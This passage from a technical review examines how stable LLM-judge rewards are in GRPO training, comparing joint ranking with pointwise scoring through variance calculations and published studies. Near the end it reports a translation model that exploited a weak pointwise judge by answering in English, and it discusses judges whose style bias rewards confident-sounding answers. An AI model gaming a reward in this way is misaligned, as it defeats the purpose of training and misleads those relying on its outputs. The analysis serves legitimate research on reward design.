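For the same verdicts, the inverse-rank rule can have four times the variance of the default rule or a ninth of it, depending on which positions in the ranking vary. The reported 0.016 therefore depends partly on the conversion rule. If the judge's choice of best answer had often changed, the inverse-rank rule could have eliminated joint ranking's whole advantage over pointwise scoring.

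All four rules start from a joint ranking, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the shared call from the effect of using ranks.

### A replication that would settle the question

As of December 2026, the paper appears to have no later version, no public code for the stability test and no independent replication. *RankBuffer* is one of the closest later comparisons. Its ranking method beat every pointwise method it was tested against on all four benchmarks and nearly matched the strongest ranking method, from *RRC*, with less than half the judge tokens. These results cover the trained models' performance and token use, but not whether the rewards were more repeatable.

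A replication could start with the same design of 500 questions with eight answers each and keep only the groups with at least two correct answers. The judge would evaluate the same correct answers in every format, so fixed zeros couldn't affect the comparison. The tester would report how many answers each group contained and how often the judge tied them.

All the prompts would include the reference answer, the warning about the image and the same description of good reasoning. The tester would compare the four combinations described earlier: separate scores, sorted separate scores, joint scores and joint ranks. The tester would also run the two original prompts to check whether they reproduce the published figures.

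With ten repeats and 500 groups averaging five correct answers each, separate scoring would take 25,000 calls, and joint scoring and joint ranking would take 5,000 each. That is about twice as many calls as in the original test, before adding the original prompts or other judges. Testing at least one judge from another developer and a second temperature would show whether the result generalizes.

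The tester would keep the answers in the same order for half of the repeated joint rankings and shuffle them for the other half. Any extra variance in the shuffled half would come from order effects.

The tester should also change which answers appear together. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) studies how the choice of candidates affects the verdicts of judges of generated images. It proves that if an added candidate gets the same result against all the others, for example by losing to every one, and no other verdict changes, then the gaps between the original candidates' rewards keep the same proportions when rewards are based on counting wins. Under Jia and colleagues' rule, adding a clearly worse fifth answer changes the rewards of the first four from 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 to 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All the gaps shrink by a quarter, so the advantages computed among those four stay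 the same. If these advantages change on average over many calls, the extra answer must have influenced the judge's other verdicts. The original test couldn't detect this because it kept each set of answers fixed.

The main outcome would be the repeat variance of the advantages, along with the ICC within each question. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole groups, because the answers in one joint call share its errors. The results could point to several explanations:

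| Result | Likely explanation of the original finding |
|---|---|
| Joint ranking loses its lead when both formats judge the same answers | Fixed zeros for answers that the judge never ranked |
| The lead disappears when both prompts include the reference answer | The reference answer |
| The lead disappears when the tester shuffles the answers | A consistent preference for certain positions |
| Sorted separate scores are as steady as joint ranks | Replacing scores with ranks |
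| Joint scores are steadier than separate scores, and sorting the separate scores doesn't help | Judging the answers in one call |

Several of these could be true at once, so the tester should change one thing at a time and report how much of the gap each change removes.

The replication also needs to test accuracy. The tester could copy some of the correct answers and insert a known mistake into each copy, such as a dropped minus sign, without changing the final answer. A useful judge should place the original above the flawed copy on nearly every repeat.

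## When does judging answers together make rewards less stable?

A shared call can cancel differences in strictness, but a ranking may still vary more than separate scores when the answers are nearly equal. With only two correct answers and no ties, Jia and colleagues' rule gives the winner +0.5 and the loser −0.5, however close they are. Let p be the probability that a call reverses the judge's usual order. Each answer's reward then takes one of two values a full point apart, so its variance is:

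repeat variance = p × (1 − p)

Pointwise scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a variance of 0.01, however close the answers are.

| Chance that a call reverses the order | Variance of the ranking reward | Multiple of the pointwise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 9 |
| 25% | 0.188 | 19 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 25 |

A ranking of two answers has to keep the same order in about 99% of calls to be as stable as those scores. A close pair causes less variance in a longer ranking. If two neighboring answers are equally likely to appear in either order, the variance for each is 0.028 in a ranking of four and 0.005 in a ranking of eight.

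These raw variances exaggerate the problem in one case. If a group contains only two answers, GRPO gives +1 and −1 to any two different scores, so scores of 0.81 and 0.79 have the same effect on training as a ranking. The two methods do differ when a verifier supplies part of the reward. In a group of eight with two correct answers of equal quality, adding the ranking reward gives totals of 1.5, 0.5 and six zeros, so the correct answers get advantages of +2.5 and +0.5. Adding separate scores of 0.9 and 0.7 to the verifier's reward instead gives them +1.86 and +1.60. If the judge reverses the order of the two correct answers, each one's advantage changes by 2 with the ranking and by about 0.26 with the scores.

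### Ties help only if the judge declares them consistently

One remedy is to let the judge declare a tie, which gives both answers a reward of zero. If the judge does this with probability t and otherwise picks a winner at random, the variance is 0.25 × (1 − t), so the judge has to declare a tie in 96% of calls to reduce it to 0.01. If the judge always picks the same answer when it doesn't declare a tie, the variance is lower, at 0.25 × t × (1 − t), but can still reach 0.0625.

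Judges often avoid ties even when a tie is the right verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with answers that followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions, which a program could check. They rewrote each answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and told four open-weight judges to consider only the formatting, so both versions were equally good by that criterion. When the judges compared the two directly, they declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, although the prompt offered that option. When they scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, the scores were equal in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases.

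The coarse scale probably helped, since two answers that follow every instruction can both get a 7. The program also read the verdicts from token probabilities, without asking for a written critique. Writing one might have led the judges to notice that neither answer broke a rule. Jia and colleagues' prompt discourages forced orderings much more firmly, so their judge may have declared ties more often.

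### Repeated comparisons of closely matched answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measures near-ties in the most detail. It used 29 questions from ten categories, with one answer to each question from GPT-4o and one from GPT-4o mini. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, at temperature 1. For each question, each judge compared the two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4.

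| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Average flip rate at temperature 0 (10 trials) | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Average gap between the two answers' mean scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Pooled ICC of the scores | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The median is far below the average because a minority of questions caused most of the flips. Both judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge and roleplay questions, but on coding questions GPT-4o mini averaged 39% and GPT-4.1 mini 22%.

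Ties didn't remove the instability. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate of 56% came from a reasoning question on which its most common verdict was a tie, in just 44% of trials. Under Jia and colleagues' rule, the repeat variance for that question would be between 0.11 and 0.14. On a coding question, the same judge called a tie in 92% of trials, and the variance would still be about 0.02, twice that of the pointwise scores in the first example. (The paper describes 56% as worse than a fair coin, but with three possible verdicts, random choice can produce a flip rate of 67%.)

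Across all 29 questions, the flip rates imply that rewards based on a comparison had an average variance of 0.02 to 0.09 over repeated judgments, depending on how many of the less common verdicts were ties. The separate scores had a variance of 0.36 on the 10-point scale, or about 0.004 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Comparing the answers therefore made the variance of the rewards roughly 5 to 20 times higher.

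But the comparisons picked the same winner more consistently. A score variance of 0.36 means the difference between two separate scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the noise followed a bell curve, the answer with the lower mean would get the higher score about 34% of the time with an average gap of 0.36 points, and about 41% of the time with a gap of 0.19. Whole-number scores would turn many of these reversals into ties, but the comparisons' flip rate of about 14% still compares well. The comparisons look worse in raw variance because each reversal shifts the reward by a full point, while a reversal between two separate scores usually shifts it very little.

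The paper concludes that direct comparison creates winners where no real difference exists, because the judges chose winners even though the average scores barely differed. Comparisons might instead detect small, real differences that are lost when both answers score above 9. The per-question results fit this explanation at least partly. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 14, though the paper's summary table lists 8 and 10. Random choices wouldn't produce such consistent verdicts. The judges might still be consistently preferring style rather than quality, and the study has no human verdicts on the same answers that could show which explanation is right.

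The paper is also unclear about the order in which the judge saw the answers. The methods section describes a random order in each trial. The results section defines "A" as the answer shown first and treats GPT-4o mini's preference for A on 21 of 29 questions as evidence of position bias, but the limitations section identifies A as GPT-4o mini's own answer. If so, the 21 wins could reflect a preference for its own writing. A strong position bias would also be hard to reconcile with this judge's 2.8% flip rate at temperature 0, because random ordering would then change the winning answer about half the time.

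The same uncertainty affects the flips that remained at temperature 0, which the paper attributes to small calculation differences in OpenAI's service. If the order was random, some of these flips may be order effects instead, including those on the one question where GPT-4.1 mini had a flip rate of 50%. The study used only 29 questions and two judges from the same company, so the averages may not carry over to other judges. It also didn't test lists of more than two answers.

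### Order effects

Some judges give a different verdict when the same two answers trade places. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test for this, called SAGE, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. A pair is stable if the same answer wins both times or both verdicts are ties. Any other result is unstable, including a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The instability score is the share of unstable pairs.

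SAGE has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes them much more like a group of rollouts. Feng and colleagues tested two judges at five temperatures, and results for three of those temperatures appear here.

| Judge | Answers | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.9 |
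|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-30B | Easy | 0.160 | 0.164 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.415 |

Instability hardly changes with temperature, which suggests that random token choices don't cause most of it. In a separate check that supports this, Feng and colleagues ran a judge 20 times on each of 800 inputs without changing the order of the answers. About 97% of its verdicts matched the most common one for that input. At that rate, two calls on the same input would disagree at most about 6% of the time, far less than the 38% that Qwen3-4B reached on hard pairs when the order changed. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the paper doesn't name the judge in this check or report how close the answers were.

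The effect varies a lot between judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the steadiest of the 13 general-purpose models in the main comparison, with an instability of 0.072 on the easy answers and 0.250 on the hard ones. Qwen2.5-7B, which Feng and colleagues tested separately, reached 0.815 on the hard answers. A judge that guessed at random, with no preference for either position, could reach at most 0.67, so this model must often have chosen by position. Written critiques had no consistent effect. When Feng and colleagues asked for a verdict without a critique, instability on the hard answers fell from 0.467 to 0.349 for DeepSeek-V3 but rose from 0.413 to 0.649 for Qwen3-30B.

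If the order of the answers stays fixed between repeats, a more biased judge can look steadier. When two answers are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first with probability b, the repeat variance of the ranking reward is b × (1 − b), which falls as b rises from 0.5 toward 1. If the tester shuffles the answers before each call, each answer comes first half the time and wins half the time, so the variance is 0.25 whatever the value of b.

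| Chance of picking the first answer | Variance in a fixed order | Variance with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.25 |

When the order of the answers is shuffled, a reward's variance is the average variance within each order plus the variance of the average reward across orders. A fixed-order test, which Jia and colleagues may have used, measures only the first part.

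The order of answers in the prompt affects training even though the judge usually ranks each group only once. Rollouts have no natural order, so their positions are arbitrary. If the judge favors the first position, training reinforces whichever answer is placed there. This adds random noise to the training signal, even if the judge would always give the same ranking for the same ordering.

With two answers, running the judge on both possible orders removes a simple preference for one position, but eight answers have 40,320 orders, too many to run in practice. Rotating the list so that each answer appears in each position once takes eight joint calls, as many as pointwise scoring needs, with much longer prompts.

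### Rankings of four answers

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether joint rankings stayed the same when they reworded the request and shuffled the answers. Each of their 1,097 test items has four answers in different styles, such as a terse formal definition and a chatty explanation of the same term. For each answer, they wrote a request that makes it the best choice, along with two paraphrases of that request. Each judge model ranked the four answers once per wording, without ties, and saw them in a new random order each time. Zhou and Li counted a ranking as consistent only if all three calls gave the same order. They also had the same models score each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10.

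| Judge and format | Same order under all three wordings | Best answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, joint ranking | 16.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, pointwise scoring | 40.0% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, joint ranking | 10.1% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise scoring | 42.3% | 29.2% |

Joint ranking was much less consistent but clearly more accurate. The small judge Qwen2.5-7B gave the same joint ranking 1.6% of the time, not far above the 0.2% expected from random orders. The larger judges were well above that random baseline. If each call independently had the same probability of giving the judge's usual order, that probability would have to be about 55% to produce 16.3% agreement across three calls, and about 47% to produce 10.1%. The pointwise results would require about 75%.

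These figures are weaker evidence against joint ranking than they appear, because the test measures several things at once. The wording of the request and the order of the answers changed between calls, and the sampled tokens may have changed too. Paraphrasing alone can have a large effect. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model that scores each answer separately and without sampling, kept the same order under all three wordings in only 58% of cases. Pointwise scoring also allowed ties, which joint ranking did not, and a judge that gave every answer the same score would count as perfectly consistent.

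Requiring an exact match also ignores the size of the changes. Swapping third and fourth place counts as much as reversing the whole list, though the swap moves two rewards by a third of a point and the reversal moves the top and bottom rewards by a full point. Zhou and Li suggest that rankings are unstable because four answers have 24 possible orders. Longer lists would do worse on their measure, but their rewards wouldn't necessarily be less stable. With eight answers, if a coin flip decides the order within each of the four neighboring pairs, two calls give the same ranking only 1 time in 16, but the repeat variance is just 0.005. No published test seems to have measured how the variance of the rewards themselves changes with list length.

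### When the other answers change the verdict

In a joint call, the verdict on two answers can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by having two Llama 3 models rank answers A and B with a third answer, C, and then with D in place of C. The researchers kept the relative order of A and B in the prompt the same. The table shows how often replacing the third answer reversed the ranking of A and B.

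| Judge | Third answer shown last | Third answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The test has no control in which the judge ranks the same three answers twice, so ordinary sampling noise may explain some of the reversals. Reversals were more common when the third answer came first, however, which suggests that its content or position affected how the judge assessed the other two. The test also used old models. Xie and Alanwar's experiment, which did compare new batches with trivial changes, supports the general point but used unrelated items.

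Suppose a GRPO group contains answers A, B and C, and D replaces C. In pointwise scoring, the advantages of A and B change, but their order doesn't, because their scores come from separate calls. In joint ranking, their order can change too. The model generates new rollouts each time a question is used in training, so an answer that beats another in one group may lose to an equivalent of that other answer in the next.

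Feng and colleagues think that judges apply different criteria depending on which answers they see, and call this situational preference. For example, a judge might weigh brevity heavily when one answer is very long and ignore it otherwise. To test this, they had judges write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair. Instability under swapped orders fell by 16.1%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain some of the instability, but most of it remained. A joint call should use one set of criteria for the whole group, though the next group may get a different set.

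### Preference cycles

A judge that compares answers in pairs can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles in sets of four answers to questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2. Depending on the judge, 5% to 9% of the sets contained at least one cycle, with GPT-5.2 at 5.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 8.2%. Picking every winner at random would produce a cycle in 62.5% of the sets.

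The other verdicts may have been unsteady despite the low cycle rates. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D. If the judge's only mistake is to prefer B to A, the verdicts still fit a consistent order (B, A, C, D), so no cycle appears. The same is true of a single mistake about any two neighbors in the correct order, where the quality gap is smallest. A single mistake creates a cycle only if it involves one of the three other pairs (A and C, B and D, or A and D). When mistakes are rare, the cycle rate is therefore about three times the average error rate on those three pairs, so a cycle rate of 5% to 9% corresponds to an error rate of only 2% or 3%.

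Liu and colleagues attribute most cycles to random error but acknowledge that some may reflect real conflicts. One answer might be the most accurate, another the clearest and a third the most complete, and the judge might weigh these qualities differently in each comparison. A systematic order effect could also create cycles. The cycle rate can't separate these causes because it is measured without repeating the comparisons.

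When SAGE tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard answers, swapping the order of two answers caused far more inconsistency than cycles did. Feng and colleagues calculated how many of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to fit one consistent ranking, and the average was 4.08. The model's instability score of 0.250 means that an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs got conflicting verdicts in the two orders, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.33 changes per question for contradictions among the pairs that the judge decided consistently.

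Prompts that encourage ties reduce cycles because a tie removes a verdict that could be part of a cycle. Among the four prompts Liu and colleagues compared for Qwen3-32B, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the one with the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). Their paper is inconsistent about whether ties count as mistakes, so part of the accuracy loss may come from counting them that way.

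A joint ranking can't contain a cycle because it is a single ordered list, but the judge's underlying preferences may still conflict. If a judge would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons, a joint ranking has to contradict at least one of those preferences, and different calls may contradict different ones. When a program counts wins from pairwise verdicts, a three-way cycle gives each answer one win and equal rewards, whereas a strict joint ranking gives one answer +0.5 and another −0.5.

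### Style can decide close comparisons

Rewards can also be unstable when an answer's wording changes but its quality doesn't. In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. They then had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when the judge scored the two answers separately. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three styles.

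The difference is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. On a seven-point scale, a small stylistic preference can still leave two answers tied, and a tie doesn't count as a new winner. A rewrite may also improve an answer in ways a reasonable judge would reward, and MT-Bench has no objective measure of quality to rule this out. The formatting test avoids this second problem because a program could check whether each answer followed the instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive still sharply lowered the accuracy of direct comparisons but not of separate scores, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two of the three instructions.

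A judge that always prefers the more confident answer gives the same verdict every time, even when the tester shuffles the answers, but training on its verdicts would teach the model to sound certain. Unlike random noise, this bias doesn't average out over many updates.

Scoring answers separately reduces such effects partly because it is less sensitive to any difference between answers, including the real errors in Yang and colleagues' translation test.

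## Do steadier rewards train better models?

Rewards that vary less when the judge repeats an evaluation should, in theory, train better models, as long as the judge still distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Several teams trained better models after changing how the judge worked, but each change also affected what the judge rewarded or how clearly it separated the answers, so the benefit of lower variance alone is still unknown.

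### How judge noise reaches the model

Under GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* works out what judge noise does to that gap. Suppose the judge's score for each answer is its true quality plus a random error that averages zero. Then:

observed gap = true gap + (the answer's own error − the group's average error)

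If the errors are independent and each has a variance of σ², the part in brackets has a variance of σ² × (1 − 1/G) in a group of G answers. This is slightly less than σ² because the answer's own error is also part of the average. The paper then compares the signal with the noise:

signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) = variance of the true gaps ÷ σ²

If the errors follow a bell curve, an answer that is truly one standard deviation above or below the group's average gets an advantage with the correct sign with this probability:

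chance of a correct sign = Φ(√SNR ÷ √(1 − 1/G))

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

If the true scores in a group of eight answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge's errors do too, the SNR is 1. Subtracting the group's average leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(7/8), or 0.094. An answer whose true score is 0.1 above average is then 1.07 standard deviations above zero, and it gets a positive advantage 86% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, training discourages an answer it should reinforce. An answer whose true score is 0.03 above average gets a positive advantage only 63% of the time.

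Most answers lie within one standard deviation of the average, so the paper calls its own figures optimistic. The last column below gives the average over all true gaps, assuming they also follow a bell curve. The second column converts the SNR to the ICC, using ICC = SNR ÷ (1 + SNR).

| SNR | ICC within the group | Correct sign, one standard deviation from average | Correct sign, averaged over all answers |
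|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 78% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 86% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 93% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 98% | 85% |

Jia and colleagues reported that joint ranking reduced noise variance by 37.6%. If the SNR starts at 1, that reduction raises it to 1.6 and raises the average chance of a correct sign from 75% to 79%. The gain is modest, and the estimate holds only if the true gaps stay the same. They would change if the program also replaced scores with ranks.

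The formula also assumes that the errors of different answers are independent. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* lists correlated errors among the reasons real training may do worse than the formula predicts, but whether they hurt depends on the kind of correlation. If every pair of errors in a group has the same positive correlation r, subtracting the group average removes the shared part, in the same way that call severity cancels, and leaves a noise variance of σ² × (1 − r) × (1 − 1/G). With r = 0.5, an SNR of 1 is then as good as an SNR of 2 with independent errors.

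Repeating a call on identical text may also miss much of the noise. In the paper, three judges scored 60 travel plans from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, then scored versions with the same content but different wording, order or layout. For the better plans with eight travelers, the score variance was 0.42 over exact repeats and 1.10 over the reworded versions.

### Random errors slow training and consistent errors steer it

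Independent errors that average zero mostly cancel over many groups, while the true gaps add up. But these errors mean the model needs more groups to learn the same thing.

A consistent scoring error accumulates over training, just as real differences in quality do. Suppose a judge scores confident answers 0.05 too high, and its random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If a confident answer and a plain one are equally good, the confident one scores higher about 64% of the time, so the bias is hard to notice in any single pair. Over 1,000 such pairs, the random error in the average difference shrinks to about 0.0045, while the bias is still 0.05. Training then reliably teaches the model to sound confident. Averaging several judge calls per answer wouldn't help, because the average converges on the biased score.

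A noisy judge without this bias could therefore train a better model than a steadier judge with it, given enough training.

### Why similar answers make noise worse

Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, the judge's errors matter most when the answers in a group are similar in quality. Suppose those errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores in a varied group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors are a quarter as large as the real differences between answers. If the true scores in a uniform group have a standard deviation of 0.02, the errors are 2.5 times as large.

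| | Varied group | Uniform group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true scores | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of judge errors | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of observed rewards | 0.206 | 0.054 |
| Share of reward variance that is noise | 6% | 86% |
| Standard deviation of advantages | 1 | 1 |

The division gives the uniform group as much influence on the model's training as the varied group, instead of about a quarter as much, even though the uniform group's advantages are mostly noise. Yang and colleagues followed an existing variant of GRPO and left out the division when they trained their joint judge with reinforcement learning.

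Noise also weakens the useful part of the signal, because it increases the standard deviation that each gap is divided by. When the SNR is 1, an answer that should have an advantage of +1 gets only about +0.7 on average.

A verifier limits the effect of judge errors in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If four of eight answers are correct, the verifier's rewards alone have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an error of 0.1 in the judge's score changes an advantage by only about 0.2. If all eight are correct and equally good, the rewards differ only because of judge errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.1 changes an advantage by about 1. Groups like this become more common as the model improves, so judge noise may matter most late in training.

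### A steady judge can still teach slowly

Reducing noise helps only if real differences remain. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers a model is likely to write. Their "reward variance" is the between-answer kind. They show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

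1 ÷ (average reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10. Because token probabilities come from a softmax, the gradient used to adjust the model is close to zero when likely answers get similar rewards. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also close to zero, so the gradient can't grow rapidly once training starts.

The result holds however accurate the reward model is. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, regardless of the gaps between their scores. A reward model that scores three answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 in the correct order has perfect accuracy but provides almost no training signal. They show that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. This is possible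 because their example counts all possible answers equally, including a vast number that the model being trained would almost never write. A reward model can misorder most of those and still clearly reward a good answer that the model being trained often produces.

The proof of the comparison covers a simplified model that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and both results assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect one separated the answers more.

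The proof concerns raw rewards, but GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which widens small gaps. With a noiseless reward model, this should offset part of the problem, though Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions carry over to GRPO in practice. With a generative judge, the division also amplifies the noise, so a judge that becomes steadier by giving every answer nearly the same score may be no more useful than before.

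### Did joint ranking train a better model?

Jia and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with four different rewards. Each run used groups of eight and went through the training questions twice. They tested the models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Reliability-conditioned accuracy counts only correct answers whose reasoning supports them.

| Training reward | Reliability-conditioned accuracy | Plain accuracy | Correct answers with mismatched reasoning |
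|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| Verifier alone | 47.4% | 53.6% | 6.2% |
| Verifier and step-by-step reward model | 46.8% | 49.1% | 2.3% |
| Verifier and pointwise scoring | 52.3% | 53.8% | 1.5% |
| Verifier and joint ranking | 54.7% | 55.9% | 1.2% |

The step-by-step reward model labels each reasoning step true or false and averages the labels. It writes no critique, so its rewards may well have been steadier than those of either judge, although the paper didn't measure this. Training on its rewards still produced the worst of the four models.

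With 2,500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each figure has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,500), or about one percentage point. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison between joint ranking and pointwise scoring more precise than it would be if their results were independent. Independent results would give the difference a standard error of 1.4 points, so the measured gap of 2.4 points would be 1.7 standard errors. If instead one model was right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, for example, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the gap would be 2.7 standard errors.

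This calculation accounts only for the choice of test questions. Two training runs with the same reward can also reach different scores, and Jia and colleagues seem to have trained only one model per reward. In a separate comparison of training data, they report another run on the same questions, apparently with the verifier alone, that ended at 49.9% instead of 47.4%. They don't explain this 2.5-point difference, which is as large as the gap between joint ranking and pointwise scoring.

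The gain is also less evenly spread than the paper suggests. Joint ranking beat pointwise scoring by 7.0 points on WeMath, 3.8 on MathVista, 1.2 on MMMU and 0.4 on MathVision, and lost by 0.2 on MMMU-Pro. Without WeMath, the average gain falls from 2.4 points to 1.3.

Joint ranking's advantage over the verifier alone is much larger, at 7.3 points, but part of it depends on when training stopped. The verifier-only model peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps and then declined until training ended at step 140. Joint ranking's advantage over that peak was 3.5 points.

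### Why lower variance may not explain the gain

Compared with the verifier alone, pointwise scoring raised plain accuracy by 0.2 points and cut mismatched reasoning by 4.7 points. Joint ranking raised plain accuracy by another 2.1 points and cut mismatched reasoning by a further 0.3. Most of joint ranking's advantage over pointwise scoring therefore came from more correct answers, even though the ranking judge never compares right answers with wrong ones.

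A difference in the reward rules could explain this. In pointwise scoring, the program adds the judge's score to the verifier's reward for every answer, right or wrong. Suppose a group has four correct answers with a judge score of 0.8, two wrong answers with tidy reasoning that also score 0.8, and two wrong answers with messy reasoning that score 0.2. The total rewards are 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the advantages are +0.95, −0.51 and −1.39. Training discourages the tidy wrong answers about a third as strongly as the messy ones. Under joint ranking, all four wrong answers get a total reward of 0 and the same negative advantage.

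The effect is stronger when all eight answers are wrong. The verifier and joint ranking then give every answer zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If pointwise scoring gives one answer 0.7 and the others 0.3, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and training strongly reinforces it. This may sometimes help, since a nearly correct derivation is better than nonsense, but it may also teach the model to write convincing mistakes.

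The two rewards also differed in strength. Jia and colleagues weighted the judge's contribution equally in both cases, but the scores from a strict ranking of four answers always have a standard deviation of 0.37, while pointwise scores for four correct answers might all lie between 0.7 and 0.9. In that case, joint ranking would push the model harder toward the best-reasoned answers, and a larger weight on the pointwise scores might have had a similar effect. These differences, and the reference answer that only the ranking judge saw, make it impossible to tell how much of the 2.4 points came from steadier rewards.

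### Joint judging and score saturation in translation

Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that joint judging helps, but their evidence is about how well a judge separates answers, not how repeatable its judgments are. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs whose order matches the correct one, on six sets of translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rose from 56.2% when it scored each translation separately to 70.1% when it judged them together. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 51.7% to 67.7%. Random guessing would get 40.0%. Gemini gained the most on the set with idioms and slang, which accounts for a large part of its average gain. On the other five sets, its average rose from 57.2% to 66.4%.

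Ties count as mistakes unless the translations are equally good. This matters because judges tend to give the top score to many answers that differ in quality, which Yang and colleagues call score saturation. Depending on the test set, Gemini gave the top score to 28–64% of translations in separate calls and 22–40% in joint calls. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 19–47% in separate calls and 3–13% in joint calls.

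A saturated judge can look extremely steady, but saturation removes the training signal. If 64% of answers get the top score and the scores are independent, 41% of pairs and 17% of groups of four will be tied at the top. The real figures are probably higher, because easy sentences tend to get several good translations.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small translation model with GRPO, with rewards from either their joint judge or a pointwise generative judge built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the translations out of 100.

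| Test | Before GRPO | Pointwise judge | Joint judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, general | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| Chinese to English, idioms and slang | 80.8 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| English to Chinese, general | 76.8 | 45.5 | 87.9 |
| English to Chinese, idioms and slang | 74.3 | 46.4 | 84.4 |
| English to seven other languages | 65.7 | 8.2 | 83.9 |

The model trained with the pointwise judge collapsed when translating out of English, because it had learned to answer in English instead of the target language. The judge consistently failed to penalize this error, which the model learned to exploit, and rewards rose close to the maximum early in training. Random noise in the scores can't have this effect, because it doesn't reliably favor any kind of answer.

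When the target language was English, this exploit wasn't available, and models trained with the two judges performed similarly. The model trained with the joint judge scored 0.8 and 3.1 points higher when graded by gpt-oss-120b, but slightly lower on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. These two rows show the ordinary benefit of joint judging better than the collapse does.

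Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the judging format. The pointwise judge was weak, with an average ranking accuracy of 48.6% compared with 64.4% for the joint judge. The training labels also differed, since the pointwise judge learned from labels that Gemini had produced in separate calls and the joint judge learned from labels produced jointly. Joint judging has a weakness too, because it would still reward the best translation in a group if all of them were in the wrong language.

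### The most repeatable format was not the most useful

Zhang and colleagues tested judges that check answers against lists of criteria, and also measured the quality of the models trained with each judge. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions with two different judges and gave each trained model two tests, for a total of 16 comparisons.

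Counting ties, verdict-only judging, the most repeatable format, produced the best model in 3 of the 16 comparisons. Judges that gave a verdict and then a critique produced the best model in 12, and judges that wrote the critique first did so in 3. In several comparisons, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict, which can't happen if the verdict comes first.

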